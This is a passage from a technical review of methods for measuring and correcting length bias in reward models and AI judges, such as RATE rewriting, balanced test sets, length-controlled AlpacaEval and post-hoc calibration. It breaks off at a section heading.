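The improvement in quality disappeared. In the chosen half, the prompt with a limit is always the worse one, so a model can learn that any limit lowers the score, while from the rejected half it can learn that any limit raises it. Cai and colleagues found that models trained on only the chosen half scored responses that obeyed the limit lower with the limit in the prompt than with the plain prompt. Using both halves removes the shortcut, because the presence of a limit no longer indicates which prompt is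 better.

The paper describes the length scores as hovering around 50%, but they run from 33% to 46%. With about 312 pairs, 33% is far below what guessing would give. These models tended to prefer the response that broke the limit. The paper's explanation doesn't predict this, because a model that lowers every score by the same amount when there is a limit would still rank the two responses as before and score about 50%. The interaction between the limit and response length is still not fully explained.

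Another experiment varied how much of the new data the models received, from none to all in steps of 10%. Quality accuracy rose at every step, from 59.31% to 73.07% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cai and colleagues say that 40% of the data gives about 70% of the improvement, but by their figures the share is 64% for this model and 61% for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct.

The Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores are also too regular to be separate test results. They rise by 2.61, 2.34, 2.07, 1.79, 1.51, 1.24, 0.96, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.14 points, each gain about 0.27 smaller than the one before, so they lie almost exactly on a quadratic curve. None of the nine intermediate scores matches a whole number of correct verdicts out of 312, 372 or 376. These nine scores look like points on a fitted curve. The curve may describe the trend, but the points on it can't count as further measurements supporting it.

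### Reading the two scores together

Two splits give four broad combinations of results. "Low" here means near 50%. The highest realistic quality score is around 90%, which is how often the volunteers agreed with the labels.

| Quality | Length instruction | Likely diagnosis | Example (quality / length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model distinguishes better content from worse and follows the direction of a limit | Response-conditioned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (73% / 92%) |
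| High | Low | The model judges content but ignores limits | ODIN, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (71% / 50%) |
| Low | High | The model follows limits but has learned little about content, or length bias cancels out what it has learned | Empty-prompt training, Llama-3.1-8B-Base (50% / 89%) |
| Low | Low | The model has learned neither, or it follows length regardless of the prompt | Ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (56% / 49%) |

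A model in the second row needs training on word limits only if its users will set them. More word-limit pairs are unlikely to help a model in the third row, and the developer should check its accuracy on the two kinds of twins separately. High accuracy on the chosen-longer twins with low accuracy on the chosen-shorter ones suggests length bias, while about 50% on both suggests that the model has not learned to judge content. The same check distinguishes the two possibilities in the last row.

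## Can a response be rewritten so that only one attribute changes?

If the two versions in a controlled pair differ only in one attribute, such as length, a preference model that scores them differently must be reacting to that attribute. Cai and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to make the pairs for both of their splits. But a language model asked to change one attribute usually changes others too. It may fix typos, add headings or make casual text more formal. These unintended changes can affect the score more than the intended one does.

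Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, proposed a way to cancel these errors without having to list them.

### Three ways to estimate an attribute's effect

The quantity of interest is an average treatment effect: how much a reward model's score would change, on average, if a response gained the attribute and stayed the same in every other way. For any real response, only one of the two versions exists. Reber and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the effect:

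- The naive estimator takes the average score of responses that have the attribute and subtracts the average score of those that lack it. If longer responses in the data also contain more typos, it mixes the two effects.
- The single-rewrite estimator has a language model switch the attribute in each response, then compares the rewrite with the original.
- RATE has the language model switch the attribute back again, then compares the first rewrite with the rewrite of that rewrite. It doesn't use the original's score at all.

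Write R(y) for the score of response y, Re(y, w) for a rewrite with the attribute present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0), and y(w) for the ideal version, which differs from y only in the attribute. The error of a rewrite is

ε = R(Re(y, w)) − R(y(w))

Nobody can measure this error directly, because that would require the ideal version. For a response that has the attribute, RATE instead calculates

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

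and for a response that lacks it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

In both cases, the version with the attribute comes first, and a language model has rewritten both versions. RATE's estimate is the average over all responses.

Suppose a hypothetical reward model gives every response 5.0 points, adds 0.3 if it is long and subtracts 1.0 if it has typos, so the true effect of length is 0.3. The data contain one long response with typos and one short response without typos, and the rewriter always fixes typos.

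| Version | Long original with typos | Short original without typos |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Rewrite at the other length | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Rewrite of that rewrite | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The naive estimate is 4.3 − 5.0 = −0.7, which makes length look harmful. The single-rewrite estimates are 4.3 − 5.0 = −0.7 for the first response and 5.3 − 5.0 = +0.3 for the second, an average of −0.2. RATE gives 5.3 − 5.0 = +0.3 for both.

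For the first response, an ideal short version would have kept the typos and scored 4.0, so the rewrite's error is +1.0. The ideal long version is the original, which scored 4.3, so the rewrite of the rewrite also has an error of +1.0. RATE subtracts one rewrite's score from the other's, so the errors cancel.

### What has to be true for the errors to cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions.

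The first assumption is that the off-target features of a rewrite don't depend on the direction of the change. If GPT-4o fixes typos when it lengthens a response, it must be equally likely to fix them when it shortens one. In the proof, the off-target features of the second rewrite also come from the same distribution as those of the first. Fixing typos fits this well, because the second rewrite has no typos left to fix. Making the text a little more formal each time would violate it, since the second rewrite would be more formal than the first.

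The second assumption is that these features add to the score independently of the attribute. Suppose the invented reward model gave its length bonus only to responses without typos. RATE would still report an effect of 0.3, because it compares only versions without typos, but lengthening the original, typos included, would not raise its score.

Reber and colleagues describe these conditions as sufficient for the method to work, and present the theorem only as proof that such situations exist. Experiments are needed to determine whether real rewrites come close enough to meeting the conditions.

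### Experiments where the answer is roughly known

In their first test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on a reward model's score. The researchers added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. As they increased the share of misspelled words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed its opening and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6, and changing the opening back left it at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −2.0, and RATE's is zero.

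The correction doesn't have to be complete. In another review, GPT-4o fixed the typos in the first sentence and left dozens in the rest. Both rewrites had the same leftover typos, so their scores were almost equal.

To test the effect of length, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier in the second test, since the length of a review should hardly affect whether it reads as positive. They then selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate of length's effect rose sharply. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed close to zero, but only RATE's was unaffected by the selection.

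This is weaker support for using RATE to measure length bias than it may seem. A language model may add detail when it lengthens a review and drop detail when it shortens one. These changes in detail should have little effect on a sentiment classifier's score, but they should affect the score of a reward model that measures quality.

On three real reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects of length than the naive estimator. The researchers suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Their appendix gives scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of informal explanations from Reddit. Calculated from those scores, the single-rewrite estimate of the reward for length is positive for all eight answers and averages 0.019. RATE's estimate is positive for five and negative for three, and averages 0.002. Eight answers are too few to establish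 the true effect, but they suggest that much of the apparent reward for length was a reward for tidier writing.

### Expanding and compressing can cause different errors

The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a language model must add or remove something to make a response longer or shorter. If every expanded version in the invented example gains a useful detail worth 0.4 points and every compressed version loses a caveat worth 0.2, the long version scores 5.7 and the short one 4.8. RATE would then estimate an effect of 0.9, three times the true value, and repeating the procedure on thousands of responses would not reduce the error.

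One of the complete examples in *RATE* shows a milder version of the problem. The question is why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good. The original answer has about 70 words, the expanded version about 120, and the version compressed from that about 55:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, short | 0.11335 |
| Expanded | 0.12670 |
| Compressed again | 0.13770 |

The expanded version scores 0.013 higher than the original but 0.011 lower than the compressed version. The expanded version says that shaking your limbs means "engaging in an action that helps to ease" the stress, while the compressed version says it "helps ease" the stress. The two therefore differ in how tightly they are written as well as in length.

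It is debatable whether this counts as an error. If the content has to stay the same, the extra words can only be repetition or padding, so the longer version has to be less concise, and RATE then measures the effect of wordiness. In ordinary preference data, longer responses usually contain more information, so a large preference for them is compatible with a small effect of wordiness.

The original and the rewrite of the rewrite are supposed to have the same length, so Reber and colleagues treat a shift in scores between them as evidence of off-target changes. But the absence of a shift is little evidence that none occurred. If the model adds two facts when expanding a response and removes the same two when compressing it, the final text matches the original, yet the expanded and compressed versions differ by two facts. RATE cancels off-target changes that survive both rewrites, but not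 those that the second rewrite undoes, which this comparison also can't detect.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports a similar limitation in a test that has language models make an edit and then reverse it. A score for the whole round trip doesn't show how good either edit was, and a loosely specified instruction has no single correct reversal. "Make it longer" and "make it shorter" are both loosely specified.

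Some changes can't be reversed. In another example from *RATE*, GPT-4o was asked to make a list of five hit songs less helpful and reduced it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When asked to make this helpful again, it wrote a friendlier introduction but listed no songs. A heavily compressed answer can lose its facts in the same way, and a model expanding it again has to leave them out or invent new ones.

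Two later methods deal with imperfect rewrites differently. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses rewrites to find out which surface features sway a panel of AI judges, and discards any rewrite that fails automatic checks for preserved content. Its analysis distinguishes systematic error in the pairs from the error caused by having too few of them. Collecting more pairs reduces only the second. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recognise attributes such as length inside a reward model, with a separate term to absorb changes that all the rewrites share. Like RATE, this targets shared changes such as spelling corrections, but detail that appears only when a response gets longer would still look like an effect of length.

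### Padded answers and truncated answers

Another approach is to create two kinds of length difference, one where the extra words should add nothing useful and one where they should matter. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this for language models acting as judges.

For 50 expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and then a longer version with more elaboration but no new facts. The short answers average 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. For 25 truncation pairs, a program cut a thorough answer of about 485 words down to about 182, always at the end of a sentence. A judge should prefer the longer answer in these pairs because it is more complete.

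Soumik's length preference is the share of expansion pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. The first four rows below are simple rules, and the rest are the judges' results with a minimal prompt.

| Rule or judge | Length preference on expansion pairs | Accuracy on truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | +1.00 | 1.00 |
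| Always pick the shorter answer | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Flip a coin | 0 on average | 0.50 on average |
| Judge only the content | 0 if the padding adds nothing | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

Neither truncation pairs nor expansion pairs are enough alone. A judge that always picks the longer answer gets every truncation pair right, and a judge that picks at random shows no length preference on expansion pairs. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had little or no preference for padding but almost always chose the complete answer, so neither rule can explain their results. The combined results are less informative about Llama and the two Gemini models, which may have chosen the complete answer because the other was cut off, or partly because it was longer. Testing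 this would require pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

With only 50 pairs and no ties, chance alone could produce a length preference between about −0.28 and +0.28. Ties would narrow this range, but Claude's preference of −0.12 is a margin of just six pairs. It would be distinguishable from zero only if Claude had called more than about 80% of the pairs ties.

The prompt also affected the length preference. When Soumik required the judges to analyse the answers step by step first, GPT-4o's length preference rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Each figure therefore describes a model used with a particular prompt. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and the developers have since released newer models.

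Rewriting can be unreliable. In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer. (One of the paper's four main claims, that every judge had a negative length preference, contradicts these figures.) Since the generator missed the length target in about a third of cases, it may also have broken the rule against adding content, in which case some preference for the longer answer could be justified.

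### Mathematics answers with a fixed result

The grade-school mathematics test in *One Bias After Another* has a firmer basis because its labels depend on correctness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers checked the results and sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer without changing the answer.

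The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
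| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model, from 2023, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually picked the correct solution when that solution was much longer. The four newer models did worse with the long correct solutions. The paper attributes this to their developers overcorrecting when they tried to remove the preference for length. A test that checked only for a preference for longer responses would have missed this problem.

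The short correct and incorrect solutions are both direct samples from the same model, which limits differences in style. Only the long correct solution was rewritten, so the comparison has the same weakness as the single-rewrite estimator. The rewriter may have changed the tone or layout along with the length. It may also have introduced a mistake in the added explanation, since the paper describes a correctness check for the sampled solutions but not for the long ones. A lower score for a long solution with such a mistake would be justified.

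A long version of the incorrect solution would help separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered when both solutions were long, length would be the likely cause of the drop. If accuracy stayed low, the rewriting would probably have made correct solutions harder to recognise. RM-Bench already allows such comparisons because it has correct and incorrect responses in each of three styles.

The design suits factual questions with a planted error but only partly carries over to open-ended answers. When neither of two answers is simply wrong, the right ranking can depend on what the extra words say. *One Bias After Another* acknowledges that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure when nobody can verify the answer.

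### Changing content while length stays fixed

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tried to vary each factor separately in open-ended responses. GPT-4o-mini produced two kinds of rewrite:

- Content-fixed rewrites change the length but keep the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler, repeating a sentence or changing the format.
- Length-fixed rewrites change the content but keep the length roughly the same, for example by removing a detail or substituting different information.

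"Roughly the same" length means that both responses fall into the same one of five bins, from very short to very long. The method assumes that a response divides approximately into content and length, that a rewriter can change one without the other, and that any preference between two responses of similar length reflects their content. The last assumption is too strong if taken literally, because two equally long responses can also differ in tone, formatting or confidence.

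A classifier checked whether GPT-4o-mini's rewrites had preserved the intended factor. It removed about 1,000 of 474,000 content-fixed pairs and 5,000 of 471,000 length-fixed pairs. Either the rewrites almost always preserved that factor or the classifier missed many failures.

To find biased preferences, Kim and colleagues started with pairs in which the preferred response was longer. They replaced one response at a time with rewrites that kept its content fixed, and counted how often the reward model's preference reversed. They classified the original preference as length-biased if it reversed in more than half of the comparisons, which happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%).

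That percentage probably reflects more than length bias. Each comparison sets a rewritten response against an untouched one, so any polishing by GPT-4o-mini affects only one side. Some rewrites also change the format on purpose. If a reward model gives two responses nearly equal scores, almost any edit could reverse its preference. Rewriting responses at their original length and counting the reversals would show how many happen without a change in length.

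Kim and colleagues then retrained a reward model on the reversed pairs and length-fixed pairs. They tested it on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, so the model no longer strongly favoured longer responses. But guessing would score about the same, and the retrained model scored between 49% and 53% in all four sections of RewardBench. The best sign that it had learned something about content was its accuracy on the factual questions in RewardBench 2, which rose from 36.4% to 46.1%, compared with 25% for guessing.

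## Can balancing or statistical adjustment separate length from quality?

Researchers can also try to separate length from quality without changing the responses, which avoids off-target changes in the text. They can balance the data by choosing pairs so that the longer and shorter responses win equally often, or adjust the scores by estimating how much of each score comes from length and subtracting it. Each method depends on an assumption about the data.

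### Balancing the winners

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI judges change their verdicts when their instructions are reworded. One part of the test uses human votes on pairs of chatbot responses. The longer response had won about 70% of the usable comparisons, so the researchers kept equal numbers of comparisons won by the longer and the shorter response.

Balancing can discard many comparisons, because a balanced set can be at most twice the size of the smaller group. The published counts imply about 907 original comparisons. The team dropped 607 that had no decisive majority, 67 whose labels contradicted another label on the same text, and one duplicate. Balancing removed 102 of the remaining 232, which left 130.

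The choice of which longer winners to drop also matters. In an invented example, three annotators vote on each of 100 pairs. The shorter response wins 30 pairs, 12 of them unanimously, and the longer one wins 70, 42 of them unanimously. An AI judge with no length preference agrees with 90% of the unanimous votes and 60% of the split ones. It is therefore right on 72% of the shorter winners. Its accuracy on the longer winners depends on which 30 the researchers keep:

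| Longer winners kept | Unanimous | Split | Judge's accuracy | Difference from shorter winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The closest votes | 2 | 28 | 62% | −10 points |
| A random sample | 18 | 12 | 78% | +6 points |
| The clearest votes | 30 | 0 | 90% | +18 points |
| Same mix of votes as the shorter winners | 12 | 18 | 72% | 0 |

Only the last method shows that the judge has no length preference.

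An earlier version of JudgeSense had this problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues had used vote margin to trim the longer winners but not the shorter ones. As a result, 16% of the votes were unanimous in one group and 54% in the other, so a judge that was good at close decisions would have looked length-biased. To fix this, they counted how many shorter winners had each combination of vote margin and number of votes, then selected longer winners to match those counts. Each group now has 49 unanimous votes, and the average margins are almost identical.

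Equal vote margins don't guarantee equal difficulty, however. If annotators lean towards longer responses, a shorter response needs a larger advantage in content to win by the same margin. The sample is also small. With about 65 pairs per group, a judge that is truly 80% accurate on both groups could show a difference of up to about 14 points by chance.

Researchers can also balance training data, but this can overcorrect for length. As a check on its own debiasing method, *Patterning in Practice* reweighted training pairs using only the difference in length. The reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style, rose by 30 points to 72.0%. On the easy comparisons, where the style difference is reversed, accuracy fell by 41 points to 46.3%, so the model favoured plainer responses. Its RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. The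 researchers had not tuned this reweighting, so a gentler version might do less damage.

### Estimating a win rate at equal length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusted a leaderboard for length instead. AlpacaEval gives each chatbot 805 instructions, and an AI judge estimates the probability that each response is better than a baseline model's. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, which was easy to manipulate. The baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 22.9% against its own standard responses when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

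The adjustment fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. For a chatbot m, baseline b and instruction x, it predicts

P(m preferred) = sigmoid[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh((L_m − L_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The first term is the general difference between the two models. In the second term, L_m and L_b are the lengths of the responses, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects this chatbot's results. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so increasing an already large length difference has little further effect. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction.

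The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the length term set to zero:

Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of sigmoid[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

For example, suppose the first term is −0.5, φ is 1 and the third term is zero. If the chatbot's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted probability of winning is 56%. Without the length term it is 38%.

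The adjustment narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This comparison covers only 38 chatbots, and the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Dubois and colleagues also tested a balanced win rate, which gives equal weight to the instructions where the chatbot's response is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter. This metric is easier to exploit. Suppose a developer keeps 20 strong responses that are slightly longer and cuts the other 785 to a few characters. If the chatbot wins 90% of the first group and none of the second, its ordinary win rate is about 2%, but its balanced win rate is 45%.

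A real attack of this kind raised the balanced win rate by 40.8 points. The regression is also vulnerable, because it can attribute losses to shortness instead of bad content. The attack raised the regression-adjusted win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, but only to 12.2% with a penalty that kept φ small.

### Subtracting the score that length predicts

The length-controlled win rate needs to know which chatbot wrote each response and which instruction it answered. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) needs only the responses' lengths and scores. It assumes that a reward model's score r(y) is the sum of an unbiased score and a bias that depends only on length:

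r(y) = r*(y) + b(L(y))

The method doesn't retrain the model or use any human labels:

1. Score a large collection of responses.
2. At each length, estimate the expected score, r̂(L), from responses of similar length. Local regression does this by fitting a line to the nearby points, with more weight on the closest.
3. Subtract the difference in expected scores from the actual difference between the two responses.

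corrected difference = [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] − [r̂(L₁) − r̂(L₂)]

Suppose a long response scores 2.0 and a short one 1.5, and the expected scores at those lengths are 1.2 and 0.4. Subtracting the expected difference of 0.8 from the actual difference of 0.5 gives −0.3, so the short response ranks higher after the correction.

The best variant, which subtracts a fixed penalty for every character and then applies the local regression, raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. Four of the models scored lower, by about one point at most. With local regression alone, the average absolute correlation between reward and response length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

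The key assumption is that the expected difference in true quality between two responses is zero, whatever their lengths. RewardBench doesn't satisfy this, because the length-only rule does well in Chat, very badly in maths and worse than guessing on average. Some of the 3.11-point gain could therefore come from shifting verdicts towards shorter responses, which are more often the correct choice on this benchmark.

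### Different prompts can distort the correction

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the local-regression correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval responses, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them this negative correlation with length was stronger than the original correlation.

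An invented example shows how this can happen. A reward model scores two responses to a factual question, of 50 and 150 words, at 1 each. It scores two responses to a request for an essay, of 250 and 350 words, at 3 each. It has no length preference on either prompt. Yet a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.8 for every 100 words, so the correction subtracts 0.8 more from the longer response to each prompt, creating a bias towards short responses.

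The difference between the prompts' scores shouldn't affect the correction, because the Bradley-Terry formula only compares responses to the same prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before the regression would avoid the error in this example.

The distortion can affect which response a reward model selects. When Lamparth and colleagues had the models choose the best of several answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the correction lowered one model's accuracy by 3.6 points. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the length-controlled win rate for two models and raised it for two others.

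*One Bias After Another*, which shares several researchers with that study, proposes removing length from the model's internal representation instead. The researchers find a direction that separates verbose from concise correct answers, then remove it before the model scores a response. With 64 candidate responses per AlpacaEval prompt, this method reduced the average absolute correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 and outperformed the local-regression correction. They derived the direction from separate AlpacaEval prompts because the one derived from mathematics answers might not suit open-ended questions.

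### What if longer responses are better?

Even a length correction within each prompt can remove real differences in quality. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly, and quality rises by an average of 0.01 per word because longer responses contain more useful facts. The expected score is 2.0 at 100 words and 4.0 at 300 words. The correction subtracts the expected score, so a 300-word answer with a quality of 5.0 gets 1.0, while a 100-word answer with a quality of 3.5 gets 1.5. The worse answer ranks higher because it is further above the average for its length.

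The same problem can occur when shorter answers are better. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a model's average score for 16,384 attempted answers fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Accuracy fell about as much, from 0.92 to 0.14. Most of the relationship between score and length therefore reflected correctness, and correcting for all of it would have removed useful information.

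Hu and colleagues make this objection by dividing quality into desirability and information mass. They define desirability as the probability that a judge accepts a response, and measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. They assume that quality increases with the sum of the two. In one test, pasting the same response three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%, so the AI judge was evidently not just rewarding length. In another, detailed responses beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

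Entropy does not distinguish useful information from irrelevant detail, though. Responses padded with broad, unrelated details had about as much entropy as ordinary ones but lost badly. Hu and colleagues attribute this to lower desirability, so information mass alone isn't enough to determine which extra words make a response better.

They also compared length-controlled win rates with human judgements. People and an AI judge compared three kinds of GPT-4 response with a standard reference answer, then with a reference answer from the same 200-word length range:

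| GPT-4 was told to be | People, standard reference | People, similar-length reference | AI judge, unadjusted | AI judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81% | 29.56% | 15.96% | 35.16% |
| Detailed | 61.61% | 56.02% | 65.83% | 54.13% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.70% | 58.88% | 70.16% | 49.37% |

Both AI-judge columns use the standard reference. The unadjusted win rates are within about 5 points of people's choices against that reference, while the length-controlled ones differ by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable and recommend comparing responses of similar length instead. With similar-length references, the AI judge's own win rates were within about 1.1 points of people's.

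### A correction that depends on the question

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that length should count more for some questions than for others. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a broad topic may want detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy may want a direct answer. Their reward model calculates

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) × l(x, y)

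Here q is a quality score, l is a length score and w is a weight that the model predicts from the prompt x. Training pushes q to be uncorrelated with length and l to be strongly correlated with it. The earlier method ODIN keeps only the quality score. These are the results on WebGPT:

| Training method | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy, chosen longer | Accuracy, chosen shorter |
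|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.23% | 0.51 | 80.55% | 35.84% |
| Balanced training data | 59.06% | −0.11 | 55.69% | 62.79% |
| ODIN | 57.92% | −0.07 | 54.92% | 60.95% |
| Question-dependent | 63.18% | −0.02 | 69.51% | 53.45% |

The balanced data had a symmetric distribution of length differences, in bins of ten tokens, which is stricter than having equal numbers of longer and shorter winners. Balancing and ODIN both removed most of the correlation with length, but they lost overall accuracy and the question-dependent model did not.

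The question-dependent model's advantage over ordinary training is less certain. Bu and colleagues also tested two other datasets and two other starting models. The question-dependent model beat balancing and ODIN in all five comparisons, but ordinary training was more accurate in three, by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

The table also can't establish that the model learned which questions need longer answers. The paper calls its two subsets "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" queries, but it sorts them only by whether the chosen response was longer. Better evidence comes from four Reddit communities, covering academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. Length tended to influence the model's verdicts more in communities where it correlated more strongly with human ratings, though four communities are a small sample.

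*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers another compromise for training chatbots. It compares several responses to a prompt and gives a bonus for brevity only to those with above-average quality scores. Brevity can then strengthen the training signal for a good response but can't make training encourage a bad one. In the researchers' tests, an earlier method that adjusts the scores themselves switched 11.73% of responses between encouraged and discouraged. The same method switched only 0.30% when the scores were pass-or-fail, because small differences in quality no longer mattered.

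### The case for adjustment

Defenders of length control can object that Hu and colleagues tested it against people's preferences between responses of different lengths, whereas the length-controlled win rate estimates what a judge would prefer if the lengths were the same. The fairer comparison is therefore with people's choices against similar-length references. The length-controlled rates in the table are closer to those choices in all three cases, missing by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, compared with 13.6, 9.8 and 11.3 for the unadjusted rates. This comparison is approximate, because GPT-4 wrote new reference answers for each length range and their quality may have changed too.

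The defenders also argue on practical grounds that a leaderboard may need to discount some useful detail to stop developers from winning with padding. AlpacaEval originally did not control for length because people had shown a preference for longer answers similar to the judge's. Once developers competed on the leaderboard, however, they could raise their scores by making chatbots verbose. Dubois and colleagues found that the chatbots that fell furthest after adjustment were open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference.

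The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena supports this argument, since an adjustment that mostly removed differences in quality should have made the ranking less like the human one. But the evidence is indirect, because Arena voters may themselves favour longer responses, and a ranking of chatbots can improve even if the adjustment reverses some correct verdicts on individual responses.

For reward models, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* offers a different defence, which is that the correction reverses fewer verdicts when a model's scores correlate less with length. This limits the harm done to models that hardly respond to length, but it doesn't protect a model whose scores rise with length for good reasons, such as the perfect one in the earlier example. Lamparth and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of overcorrection. Reducing a correction can help if it is only too strong, but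 generally won't solve the problem if it removes a part of the score that carries real information about quality.

### Choosing between the two methods

| | Balancing | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A human label for every pair | Scores and lengths for reward calibration; verdicts, lengths, and chatbot and instruction identities for length-controlled win rates |
| Main assumption | The two groups are equally difficult | Any effect to be removed is bias, not merit |
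| What it discards | Surplus pairs (102 of 232 in JudgeSense) | No pairs, but the part of the score that length predicts |
| How it fails | Trimming makes the groups unequal, or leaves too few pairs to detect a bias | It penalises useful detail, or creates a new length preference within prompts |

The methods can also be used together, by testing an adjusted reward model on a balanced set. On RewardBench, a correction can gain accuracy just by favouring shorter responses. On a balanced set, the shorter response wins half the time, so switching verdicts from longer to shorter responses at random would not be expected to help a model that is at least as accurate as guessing. An improvement would have to come from switching more wrong verdicts than correct ones.

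## What can human judgement certify?

A balanced set still relies on people to decide which verdicts are right. The miscalibration rate uses human votes more directly by comparing a preference model's choices on controlled pairs with a human majority's.

### Skew and miscalibration rate

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five attributes: length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each, they used RATE's double rewriting to make 100 controlled pairs. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie.

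For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the preference model picks the version with more of the attribute and 0 if it picks the other. Let hᵢ record the choice of the human majority in the same way. Over N pairs,

Skew = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ

Miscalibration rate = (1/N) × Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Replacing mᵢ with hᵢ in the formula for skew gives the human skew. Four reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five attributes.

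Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each attribute with the choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Random errors in the human votes would pull the human correlation towards zero, but they wouldn't make it negative. The training data may partly explain the difference between people and the model. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response was a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

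### Equal skew with different verdicts

Skew compares totals, so a model can have the same skew as people and still differ from them on most pairs. Suppose people prefer the longer version in 34 of 100 pairs. A model that also prefers it in 34 pairs, but none of the same ones, differs from people on 68 pairs. A model that chooses the longer version at random 34% of the time differs on about 45.

On sycophancy, for example, the reward models' skew was close to the human skew of about 50%, yet the models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. Guessing would have led to disagreement on about 50%.

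For length, the miscalibration rate is about 42%, estimated from the published average and the width of a confidence interval. Given the two skews, the reward models picked the longer version when people preferred the shorter one in about 34 of every 100 pairs, and made the opposite mistake in about 8. A rule that always picks the shorter version would disagree with people on only 33.7% of pairs. This is a lower miscalibration rate than the reward models have, so the rate needs a simple baseline, just as accuracy does.

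### What retraining changed

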